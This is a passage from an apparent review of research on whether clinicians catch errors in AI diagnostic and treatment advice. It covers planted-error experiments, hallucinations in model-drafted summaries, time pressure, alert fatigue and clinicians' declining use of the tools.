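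Most of the arguments on all sides concern the quality of judgements, but patients care about recovering, and better judgements may not help them recover. A correct score does no good if it arrives after treatment has begun, for example, and a wrong one is harmless if nobody would have acted on it.

Lasting skill takes the longest to measure. FSMB itself lists skill degradation among the harms of over-reliance on AI, and Bainbridge's argument implies that people who only supervise will lose the ability to step in. Dividing the work could also weaken skill, because trainees need to see many normal scans to learn what a slightly abnormal one looks like, and they will see fewer if software clears all the plainly normal ones. Such a loss could take years to appear, so an arrangement might do well in a six-month trial and still leave a hospital with fewer doctors who can tell when the software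 is wrong.

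## Whether clinicians can tell when the system is wrong

To measure how often clinicians catch a system's errors, researchers have to know where the errors are, so most plant some. They attach wrong advice to some of the scans or written cases and count how often participants follow it. The results vary widely. Junior clinicians in one experiment found fewer than one error in six, while intensive-care doctors in another stopped more than four in five. Differences between the errors probably explain much of this variation.

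### Wrong advice on mammograms

The standard reference is a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for recording how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions, a training set, were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

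| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made a large difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was correct. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which in practice could send a healthy woman for more tests.

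The experiment did not include readings without a suggestion, so the radiologists may have made some of these mistakes anyway. They missed the exact category about a fifth of the time even when the system had given it to them. Such mistakes cannot explain a fall from 82% to 46% unless the 12 mammograms were much harder than the rest, but they make the size of the effect uncertain.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers first interpreted the mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they used a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions and scores each out of 100. The final set of 60 cases included 14 in which the tool had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm. These were real errors by the tool, but they made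 up a far larger share of the cases than they would in a screening clinic.

On images where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the tool. Cancers missed in this way are omission errors. Eye tracking showed that the readers also made slightly fewer fixations on these images when they used the tool, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 without it.

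False alarms had no such effect, and in those cases the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did so with the tool, even though it had marked the image in three places. Those marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

The order of the readings complicates this, because everyone read alone first and with the tool second. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose in the second round, which would also have happened if readers had become more willing to call a mammogram normal by then. Chen's team could have tested for this by having half the readers start with the tool. Still, a fall of 32 points on cancers that most of these readers could find unaided is serious, and the eye-tracking data fit the simpler explanation that readers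 searched less when nothing was marked.

### Wrong diagnoses and invented statements

A language model's wrong answer may read just as well as a correct one. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations (from GPT-4o) along with their usual resources. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

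Half the physicians were offered error-free recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% in the group offered error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group offered some with errors. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

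These averages understate the effect of the flawed recommendations, because half of the recommendations the second group received were sound. If that group did as well as the other on its three sound cases, it named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones. The errors probably misled a substantial minority of physicians, but most still reached the right answer, some without consulting the recommendation. Physicians who had taken the course could still be misled, and only a comparison with untrained physicians could show whether the course had helped.

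Spotting a false statement is a different task from reaching the right diagnosis. Ashoo describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by GPT-4o in simulated encounters. The text contained hallucinations, which are statements that sound plausible but have no basis in the evidence or the patient's record. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

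They also did no better when the stakes were higher. Their low overall rate would be less worrying if they had missed trivial errors and caught dangerous ones. Ashoo cautions that the result may not apply to experienced physicians. Many details also have no bearing on treatment, so a clinician can overlook an invented one and still treat the patient correctly. The 15.8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often patients would avoid harm.

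The evidence closest to ordinary practice comes from a trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted as a preprint in October 2026 and described in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). Researchers randomised 153 children going home to have their discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. The patients were real and nobody had planted any errors. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

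The model added 22 statements that the chart did not support, and the doctors removed 18 of them. It also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors caught only 6. The same doctors worked on the same drafts, so their general level of care cannot explain the difference.

When a model expands an abbreviation wrongly, the chart can seem to support the error. Suppose a child's history lists "OM". The doctor who wrote it meant otitis media, an ear infection, but the model writes "osteomyelitis", an infection of the bone. A clinician who wonders where this came from will find "OM" in the record. An unsupported statement matches nothing in the chart, and a doctor who has just seen the child may remember that nobody mentioned it.

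None of the 58 final medical records contained a discrepancy that the researchers judged seriously consequential, but that is too few records to rule out rare harm. Even if one record in 20 had such a discrepancy, a sample of 58 would contain no such record about 5% of the time. The families' understanding of what they had been told was practically the same in both groups.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

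Intensive-care doctors did much better in an experiment at Imperial College London, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 38 doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis, one after another, in a simulation suite with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse.

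The doctor assessed the patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The doctor could now change the doses or ask for a senior opinion, and had to say whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. There was no time limit.

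The researchers had written the AI's recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. One recommendation was to dramatically increase noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes those that doctors did not stop but asked for a senior opinion about. Festor and colleagues reason that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose. Junior doctors asked for help more often than senior ones (70% of the time compared with 28%), but the two groups stopped or referred similar shares of the unsafe advice.

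Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe, and doctors reject 92% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4 | 675 | 679 |
| Rejected | 46 | 275 | 321 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

With review, doctors accept 4 unsafe recommendations instead of 50. They also reject about 275 safe ones, so only one rejection in seven involves an unsafe dose.

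The real trade-off may be less favourable. If only outright stops count, doctors accept eight or nine unsafe recommendations rather than four. The 92% for unsafe advice also includes requests for a senior opinion, while the 29% for safe advice does not. Doctors asked for a senior opinion on 36% of the safe recommendations. If those requests are counted too, doctors stopped or referred between 36% and 65% of safe recommendations, or roughly 340 to 620 of the 950, depending on how often they did both. Many of these requests had little to do with the AI, since doctors had already wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation.

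Rejecting safe advice does not necessarily harm the patient, because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the doctor's own safe dose may work just as well. But a hospital would normally buy such a system because it expected the recommendations to be better than its doctors' usual choices. If they are, each rejection gives up some of that benefit.

A doctor who stops a recommendation may still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence by dividing the change in a doctor's dose by the distance between the original dose and the advice:

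influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

An influence score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. A doctor who plans to give 0.20 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.28 has a score of 0.2. She is giving 40% more than she intended, even though she may feel that she has firmly rejected a dangerous dose.

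In the simulation, this measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.08 on average after unsafe recommendations and by 0.01 after safe ones. The doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected many of these doses. The shift would not have shown up in an experiment that recorded only whether doctors accepted or rejected the advice.

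### Why a plausible error is harder to catch

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, by the same team (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues), gives some idea of how the doctors recognised the unsafe doses. It analyses the 19 doctors whose tracking glasses had worked. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. They did not look appreciably more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues report that the doctors also did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin to find out what was wrong.

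The doctors may have needed only to compare the recommendation with the dose they had just chosen, because they could see at once that an unsafe one was far from it. A doctor's initial noradrenaline dose differed from the group's average by 0.04 on average. The final dose also differed from safe recommendations by 0.04, so safe advice looked much like another doctor's opinion. It differed from unsafe recommendations by 0.30. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that other intensive-care doctors who piloted the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

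If the system had recommended a dose that was too high by only 0.05, the difference would have been within the normal range of disagreement between colleagues, and a doctor would have had little reason to object. The dose could still have been wrong for some patients. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe advice extreme to find a lower limit on how often doctors follow dangerous advice, and they acknowledge that borderline recommendations might produce different results. We can therefore infer little from the 92% about errors of ordinary size.

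The bypass patient's sepsis score, which had one bad input, was an ordinary error because a score of 41 doesn't look wrong in itself. A BI-RADS category next to the correct one also looks plausible, as does a wrong diagnosis that explains most of the patient's symptoms.

A missing warning is even harder to notice, because the screen shows nothing for the clinician to check. When Chen's readers searched the images without the tool, they could evidently find most of the cancers it missed.

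Whether doctors decide before or after seeing the advice may matter as much as the size of the error. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors had to commit to a dose before they saw the advice, so they always had their own conclusion to compare it with. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion while making their rating. The experiments also differed in the size of the error, so it is unclear how much of the intensive-care doctors' success came from the extreme doses and how much from deciding first. A hospital that displays its system's advice at the start of the assessment could fall well short of the 92%.

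### Whether automation is to blame

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to Qazi and colleagues' conclusion that their trial shows automation bias. In their view, the trial shows that wrong information makes physicians worse at diagnosis, which would be true whatever the source. A confident but mistaken colleague, or a misprint in a textbook, might have led the same physicians to the same wrong diagnosis. The effect would count as automation bias only if it depended on the advice coming from a machine.

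Deciding between these explanations would require a control group that received the same errors in the same words, but attributed to a human. The researchers could tell some physicians that the recommendations came from ChatGPT and others that an experienced consultant had written them. If both groups followed the errors equally often, the problem would be wrong information in general. If the ChatGPT group followed them more often, the difference would measure the effect of automation.

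The trial also needed a group that received no recommendations. The comparison group received correct advice for every case, which may explain part of the gap between the groups. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 75% of the flawed cases correctly, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by about 13 points, to 62%, and correct advice would have raised it to 90%. If they would have diagnosed only 62% correctly alone, the wrong advice would have done no net harm.

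Other experiments include such a baseline. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students, some of whom received no explanation from the AI. Compared with no explanation, misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. For novices, wrong advice therefore seems to be worse than none. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also compares clinicians who saw AI advice with unaided ones, and examines whether the advice changes their choice of treatments it didn't mention. Neither comparison shows whether advice from a machine affects clinicians differently from advice from a person.

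Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to advice from an AI than to advice from a person. Festor and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI advice influenced people's final decisions significantly more than human advice did. In their own simulation, the nurse had three scripted attempts to talk doctors out of their decision about an unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38, both junior, gave in and accepted it. This isn't a fair comparison of human and AI influence, because the nurse spoke after the doctors had made up their minds, and they might have listened more closely to a senior colleague.

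The objection is sound, and it limits what the trial can show about physicians' attitude to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, similarly concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

The reason a doctor believed a wrong recommendation, however, makes little difference to the patient. Even if Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's preferred interpretation is right, physicians who had been taught to question the advice and were free to ignore it did not reliably filter out its errors. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy. Making doctors more sceptical of software might help if they defer to machines in particular, but if any plausible falsehood misleads them, it is more promising to reduce the number of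 falsehoods that reach them.

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, which matters when deciding what to compare the software with. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays in which 12 doctors assessed summaries without knowing whether AI or a clinician had written them. With only minor changes, they approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians' own. Approved summaries in either group may still have contained errors that the doctors missed. Researchers could test this with the same blinded method by putting identical mistakes into both kinds of summary.

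### What planted errors and simulated cases leave unknown

Researchers make the advice in these experiments wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set, for a third of the intensive-care cases and for half the cases given to Qazi's flawed-advice group. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on urgent decisions about blood transfusion and neurosurgery, the advice was wrong a quarter of the time. Researchers use such high error rates because, if only one recommendation in 200 were wrong, each doctor would have to judge hundreds of cases to produce enough errors to analyze.

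Error rates in real use depend on the product and on what evaluators count. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in clinical notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports rates that look much higher, partly because it counts affected summaries rather than sentences. Of 100 summaries written by GPT-4, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out relevant clinical information.

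The two hallucination rates are closer than they look, because a summary has many sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 40-sentence summary would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one. Most of the errors in Kornblith's study were minor, with an average score of 0.57 on a seven-point scale of potential harm. Both GPT-4 and the model Qazi used are now old, and better models should make fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, if developers find the obvious ones easiest to remove.

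Nobody knows how well detection rates from studies with frequent errors apply when errors are rare. Frequent errors may make participants more watchful than doctors on a ward. But researchers often build up trust before they introduce an error, which may make participants less watchful. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Festor and colleagues made every doctor's first case a safe one. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could give several groups the same few errors among different numbers of correct recommendations.

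Rarer errors would also mean that a smaller share of rejections was justified, even if the doctors behaved as before. Suppose the system in the earlier example improved until only 5 of its 1,000 recommendations were unsafe. Doctors who still rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones would catch four or five dangerous doses and turn down about 289 safe ones. Fewer than one rejection in 60 would be justified. Sensible doctors would presumably start to reject fewer recommendations, and they would then probably catch a smaller share of the dangerous doses too.

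Simulated cases may also overstate or understate how well doctors catch errors. A doctor in an experiment knows she is being tested and has no other patients waiting, so she may be more careful than on a busy ward. But experiments also leave out some of the chances to catch an error that a real ward offers. Festor and colleagues asked for a single decision on each patient, whereas in a real unit the doctor would see how the blood pressure responded and could adjust the dose. Intensive-care doctors also usually set a target blood pressure and leave the nurse to adjust the drug, so a nurse might notice a problem before the doctor did.

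The paediatric discharge trial avoids most of these problems, but it took place in a single department and concerned documents, not treatment decisions. Clinicians in the trial edited 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place, so hospitals cannot measure error detection by counting how often clinicians edit a draft. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the final records to see which errors survived review. Someone would also have to check both versions against the chart, because an error the clinician missed looks the same in both.

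## What time pressure and the number of data sources do to checking

In the Imperial College simulation, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but they treated one patient at a time, with no time limit. On a real unit they would have had other patients, ringing alarms and colleagues with questions. Researchers have measured those conditions fairly well, but they know much less about how such conditions affect a doctor's ability to catch a system's errors.

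### How much there is to read, and how long doctors have

*Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* (2024) reports that three general intensive care units in Oxford and Reading recorded an average of 655 data items per patient per day. The number depends on how sick the patient is and what the hospital charts. *Quantifying the volume of documented clinical information in critical illness*, an older count from children's intensive care, found 1,165 items per patient per day in 2000 and 1,471 in 2005. Children on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body had 2,354.

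Alarms add to this. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (2024) counted about 123 a day for each bed in ordinary intensive care units, and between 142 and 157 in units set up for COVID-19. On an ordinary unit with twelve beds, that is roughly one alarm a minute. Only about 11 of the 123 were red, the critical level. *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments* (2026) found a moderate correlation between how frequent alarms were and how busy staff were. It also found that technical alarms, such as those for a loose lead, outnumbered clinical ones by nine to one.

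Emergency doctors often meet a patient for the first time and have to learn the history from the chart. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured how much text those charts contained at a health system in Wisconsin. The median patient had 5 earlier notes in 2006 and 359 in 2022. The 2006 figure is so low partly because the hospital had only just started its electronic record. The 359 notes contained 58,662 words, excluding laboratory and imaging reports, and would take almost four hours to read at 250 words a minute.

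Patterson and colleagues estimate that an emergency physician has about 20 minutes per patient for everything, including examination, treatment and discharge instructions. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) analysed one observed shift from 2019 for each of 20 emergency physicians in Los Angeles. The physicians spent a median of 34% of the shift at the computer and 27% with patients. If a third of the 20 minutes goes to computer work, a physician has about seven minutes per patient to read the chart, order tests, look at the results and write notes. The physicians in the study also did a median of 1.3 hours of computer work after the shift ended.

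They rarely get those minutes without interruption. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a review published in October 2026, cites a Swedish study in which clinicians had about 5.1 interruptions an hour. If interruptions came at random at that rate, 35% of five-minute checks and 72% of 15-minute checks would include at least one. Counts vary widely, however. In an American study in the same review, observers recorded about four individual interruptions a shift, while the staff believed there had been more than 50. An Australian study of 36 emergency physicians linked interruptions to errors, though not specifically to errors in reviewing AI.

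Staff dismiss most of the alerts that interrupt them. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 kinds of alert at Mayo Clinic's hospitals between January and June 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode about 95% of the alerts of those kinds and 75% of the rest.

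The worst alerts were mostly reminders about routine tasks, not AI predictions, and some appeared at the wrong moment. One warned physicians that nobody had verified the patient's list of home medicines, but it appeared whenever they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished checking it. Staff took no action on 99% of its 303,166 appearances. Ignoring an alert like that is sensible. According to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), the information systems department at one institution counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed, whether or not clinicians found it helpful. That may be one reason such alerts remain in use.

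### A time budget for sepsis alerts

In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, the system raised 114 sepsis alerts, of which 16 were correct. The time needed to check them depends on how thorough each check is.

| Time per alert | Time for all 114 alerts | Time per sepsis case found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.9 hours | 7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 9.5 hours | 36 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 28.5 hours | 107 minutes |

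The doctor who checked the bypass patient's warning took about 15 minutes, and she already knew how to find things in the record. A doctor with five minutes could look at the vital signs, the latest blood results and the patient.

Nine and a half hours for one tool comes to about 14 minutes a ward across 40 wards of 25 patients. Spending 36 minutes to find a case of sepsis would also be reasonable if the alert led to earlier treatment. But the total time rises when repeat alerts are included. At the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, staff had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Even if each of the 16 patients set off only one true alert, staff would face between 336 and 560 alerts, which would take 28 to 47 hours at five minutes each.

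A hospital could also start from the staff time it has available. If staff could spare three hours for the 114 alerts, each alert would get about 95 seconds. That would have been enough time for the doctor to remeasure the bypass patient's blood pressure, which was the one bad input, but not to also go through the rest of his record and examine him.

The arithmetic shows that doctors often don't have time for a full check, but not how many errors a doctor misses in 95 seconds. To measure that, researchers have to vary the time and keep the rest of the task the same.

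### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Nearly all the participants were pathologists, and most had more than 15 years' experience. Laboratories need this figure for genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a falsely negative result.

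The participants first judged the images without AI, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI model and left its mistakes uncorrected. The model detected cells very accurately in about half the images and made substantial errors in the others.

To measure how far participants moved towards the AI's answer, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the influence score from the intensive-care simulation. It cannot fall outside the range from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption):

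reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − AI estimate| + |final − initial|)

A pathologist who estimated 20% without AI, then saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30%, has a reliance of 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5.

Average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). Participants' reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, about as much as the countdown raised it.

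The countdown also seemed to do less damage when participants had the AI's help:

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI estimate | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The countdown added 1.7 points to participants' error when they worked alone and 0.5 points when they had the AI estimate. The AI may have protected them from the effects of hurry, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.46). There is stronger evidence that the AI reduced their error overall.

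Participants did not adopt wrong advice more often when they were hurried. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (about 7%), a participant who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these switches occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The AI also led participants to correct 29 wrong answers, so slightly more answers became wrong than became right, even though the AI reduced the average error.

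When participants adopted wrong advice, their answers were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, which is plausible because relying more on a wrong number should produce a bigger error. But 19 cases in each condition are too few to be confident, because the size of the error varied widely within both.

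The reliance measure is also flawed because it compares estimates made two weeks apart, and people rarely give exactly the same number twice. A pathologist who ignored the AI but said 20% the first time and 25% the second would score 0.25 if the AI's estimate was 40%. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may not reflect reliance on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues could have estimated how much by having some participants repeat the task without the AI.

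These results give little support to the idea that more time alone would stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. However, pathologists normally make this estimate quickly and by eye, so the countdown shortened an already brief task. A doctor checking a sepsis score has to open several parts of the record, and may not check it at all if she doesn't have time. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in practice usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a clock.

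### Emergency doctors who stopped opening the tool

Doctors at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, responded differently. Their hospital had developed SHAKED, a system that uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments for emergency patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week evaluation published that year in *Nature Medicine*. The evaluation followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one of which had the tool.

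Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 of the tool's sampled outputs to be clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But clinicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study period, and the odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a physician with a 50% chance of opening the tool has odds of 1. The odds ratio of 0.72 means that her odds are multiplied by 0.72 for every hour she works. After one hour they are 0.72, a 42% chance. After four hours they are 0.72⁴, or about 0.27. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, and 0.27 ÷ 1.27 is about 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the hourly ratio is 0.62 to 0.83, so the chance after four hours could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 32%.

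Yesil attributes the fall in use to fatigue during shifts. Fatigue might explain why doctors used SHAKED less in the eighth hour than in the first, but it doesn't easily explain the drop between the first week and the fourth, because doctors start shifts fresh every week. Some doctors may have opened the tool out of curiosity at first and then found they could manage without it.

The decline within shifts may have other causes. Departments often fill up as the day goes on, so a doctor in her seventh hour may be busier as well as more tired. She may also be finishing work on patients she has already diagnosed, with little need for new suggestions. Comparing doctors at the same hour on quiet and crowded days would help separate these explanations.

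Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance. However, AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), an article from the hospital's supporters, reports the lead developer's view that SHAKED has already shortened admission times and waits for specialists. It also describes cases in which the system flagged important findings, such as a dangerously low potassium level in a 13-year-old boy with muscle pain.

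Doctors who never open the tool can't follow its bad advice, so they avoid commission errors. But a hospital that installs the tool to catch what tired doctors miss will get the least help from it late in the shift, when it may need it most.

### Why pressure leads to acceptance in one place and disuse in another

Rosbach and colleagues cite some earlier experiments in which people relied on automation more when time was short, and others in which they relied on it less. One explanation that fits both the pathologists and the emergency doctors is that people under pressure choose whatever takes the least effort. The pathologists had to enter a number, and the AI's number was already on the screen, so using it saved work. The emergency doctors could treat their patients without SHAKED, and opening it meant an extra step and more to read.

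Effort explains all three results better than whether the advice appeared unprompted, though the three also differ in their tasks, staff and stakes. The pathologists received their advice unprompted while the doctors had to go and get it, which might account for the difference between those two groups. But the Mayo Clinic alerts also appeared unprompted, and staff, who could dismiss an alert more quickly than act on it, overrode at least three-quarters of them.

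Physicians' use of decision support depends on the expected benefit as well as the effort. The odds that they would use SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, although the tool was presumably no easier to open then. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* gives a clearer example, with alerts that appeared when a doctor prescribed an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, a far smaller share than at Mayo Clinic. In emergency care, where time is short, they overrode only 3 of 75 (4%), compared with 52% in family and internal medicine.

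The patients' histories probably explain much of this. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. A family doctor whose patient has taken a painkiller for years without trouble has some reason to disregard a general warning about it, while an emergency doctor choosing a new drug can easily pick another. Busy doctors evidently respond to an interruption if it tells them something new and gives them an easy way to act on it.

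To test these explanations, a hospital could randomly assign shifts to show the advice either on a screen that doctors already use or only after they click a button. The researchers would include some wrong advice, with safeguards for patients, and compare busy shifts with quiet ones. If effort is the main cause, putting SHAKED's advice on the main screen should keep doctors using it late in the shift. But it should also make them more likely to follow wrong advice, as the pathologists did when they moved towards the AI's incorrect estimates. Making advice easier to reach may therefore lead doctors to use it more but also to accept it without checking.

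When a system raises no alert, doing nothing takes the least effort. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) hypothesize that clinicians take the absence of a warning as evidence that the patient is safe, and that time pressure makes this more likely by giving them a reason to stop looking. They call this "AI omission trust" but present no data of their own. The mammography readers missed more cancers when the tool had marked nothing, which is consistent with the hypothesis, although nobody tested how time pressure affected them. Karraz and Shahin add that such errors are hard to trace, because the incident report will record that a doctor missed a diagnosis but not that the absence of an alert had reassured her.

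### Whether more sources make errors harder to find

There is much less evidence about the number of data sources than about time. The main experiments on error detection did not vary the number of sources, and several gave participants only images to judge. Such tasks are also common in the wider research. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, often of one scan or recording, and only 26 concerned treatment decisions, which tend to draw on more of the patient's record.

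*Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems to Established Systems* cites the closest result, a 2011 study by Ahmed and colleagues in which people made more errors when a display showed them more intensive-care data. The citing paper attributes the problem partly to how the systems presented the data, so a better layout might have prevented some errors. The 2011 study also concerned reading a patient's data, not finding mistakes in a machine's conclusion. *Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records*, a 2025 plan for an eye-tracking study, states that researchers still do not understand how overload in electronic records affects patient safety.

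More sources could even help. The doctor in intensive care found the faulty blood pressure reading because she could compare it with a second reading from a cuff. An additional source is useful if it can contradict the others and the doctor has time to look at it.

Physicians are selective about which data they look at. In *Data utilization for medical decision making at the time of patient admission*, physicians reported what information they had used when they admitted 408 patients to intensive care. The researchers identified 51 kinds of useful information, but the physicians used a median of 11 for each patient. Being selective is probably good practice when physicians make their own diagnosis, but it is a problem when they check a model that uses dozens of inputs, because the error may be in an input they would not normally look at.

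A doctor with five minutes to check the seven parts of the record that the bypass patient's warning required would have about 43 seconds for each. Because adding sources to a fixed review time leaves less time for each one, an experiment would have to separate the two effects. Doctors could review the same case with the same wrong recommendation, but with two, five or ten sources to consult. Some would always get five minutes, and others would get more time with each added source. If only the first group missed the error more often as sources were added, the cause would be lack of time, and more staff might solve the problem. If both groups did, doctors would be struggling to combine the data even with the extra time.

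## Whether explanations, warnings and training improve review

A doctor with 95 seconds for an alert cannot read the whole record, but she might still catch an error if the system showed her where to look. Suppose a model has learned to predict pneumonia in almost anyone over 80. The doctor has nothing specific to object to if the screen shows only an 85% chance of pneumonia, but if it also shows that the prediction depends on signs of age in the patient's bones, she can recognize the bad reason and disregard the prediction.

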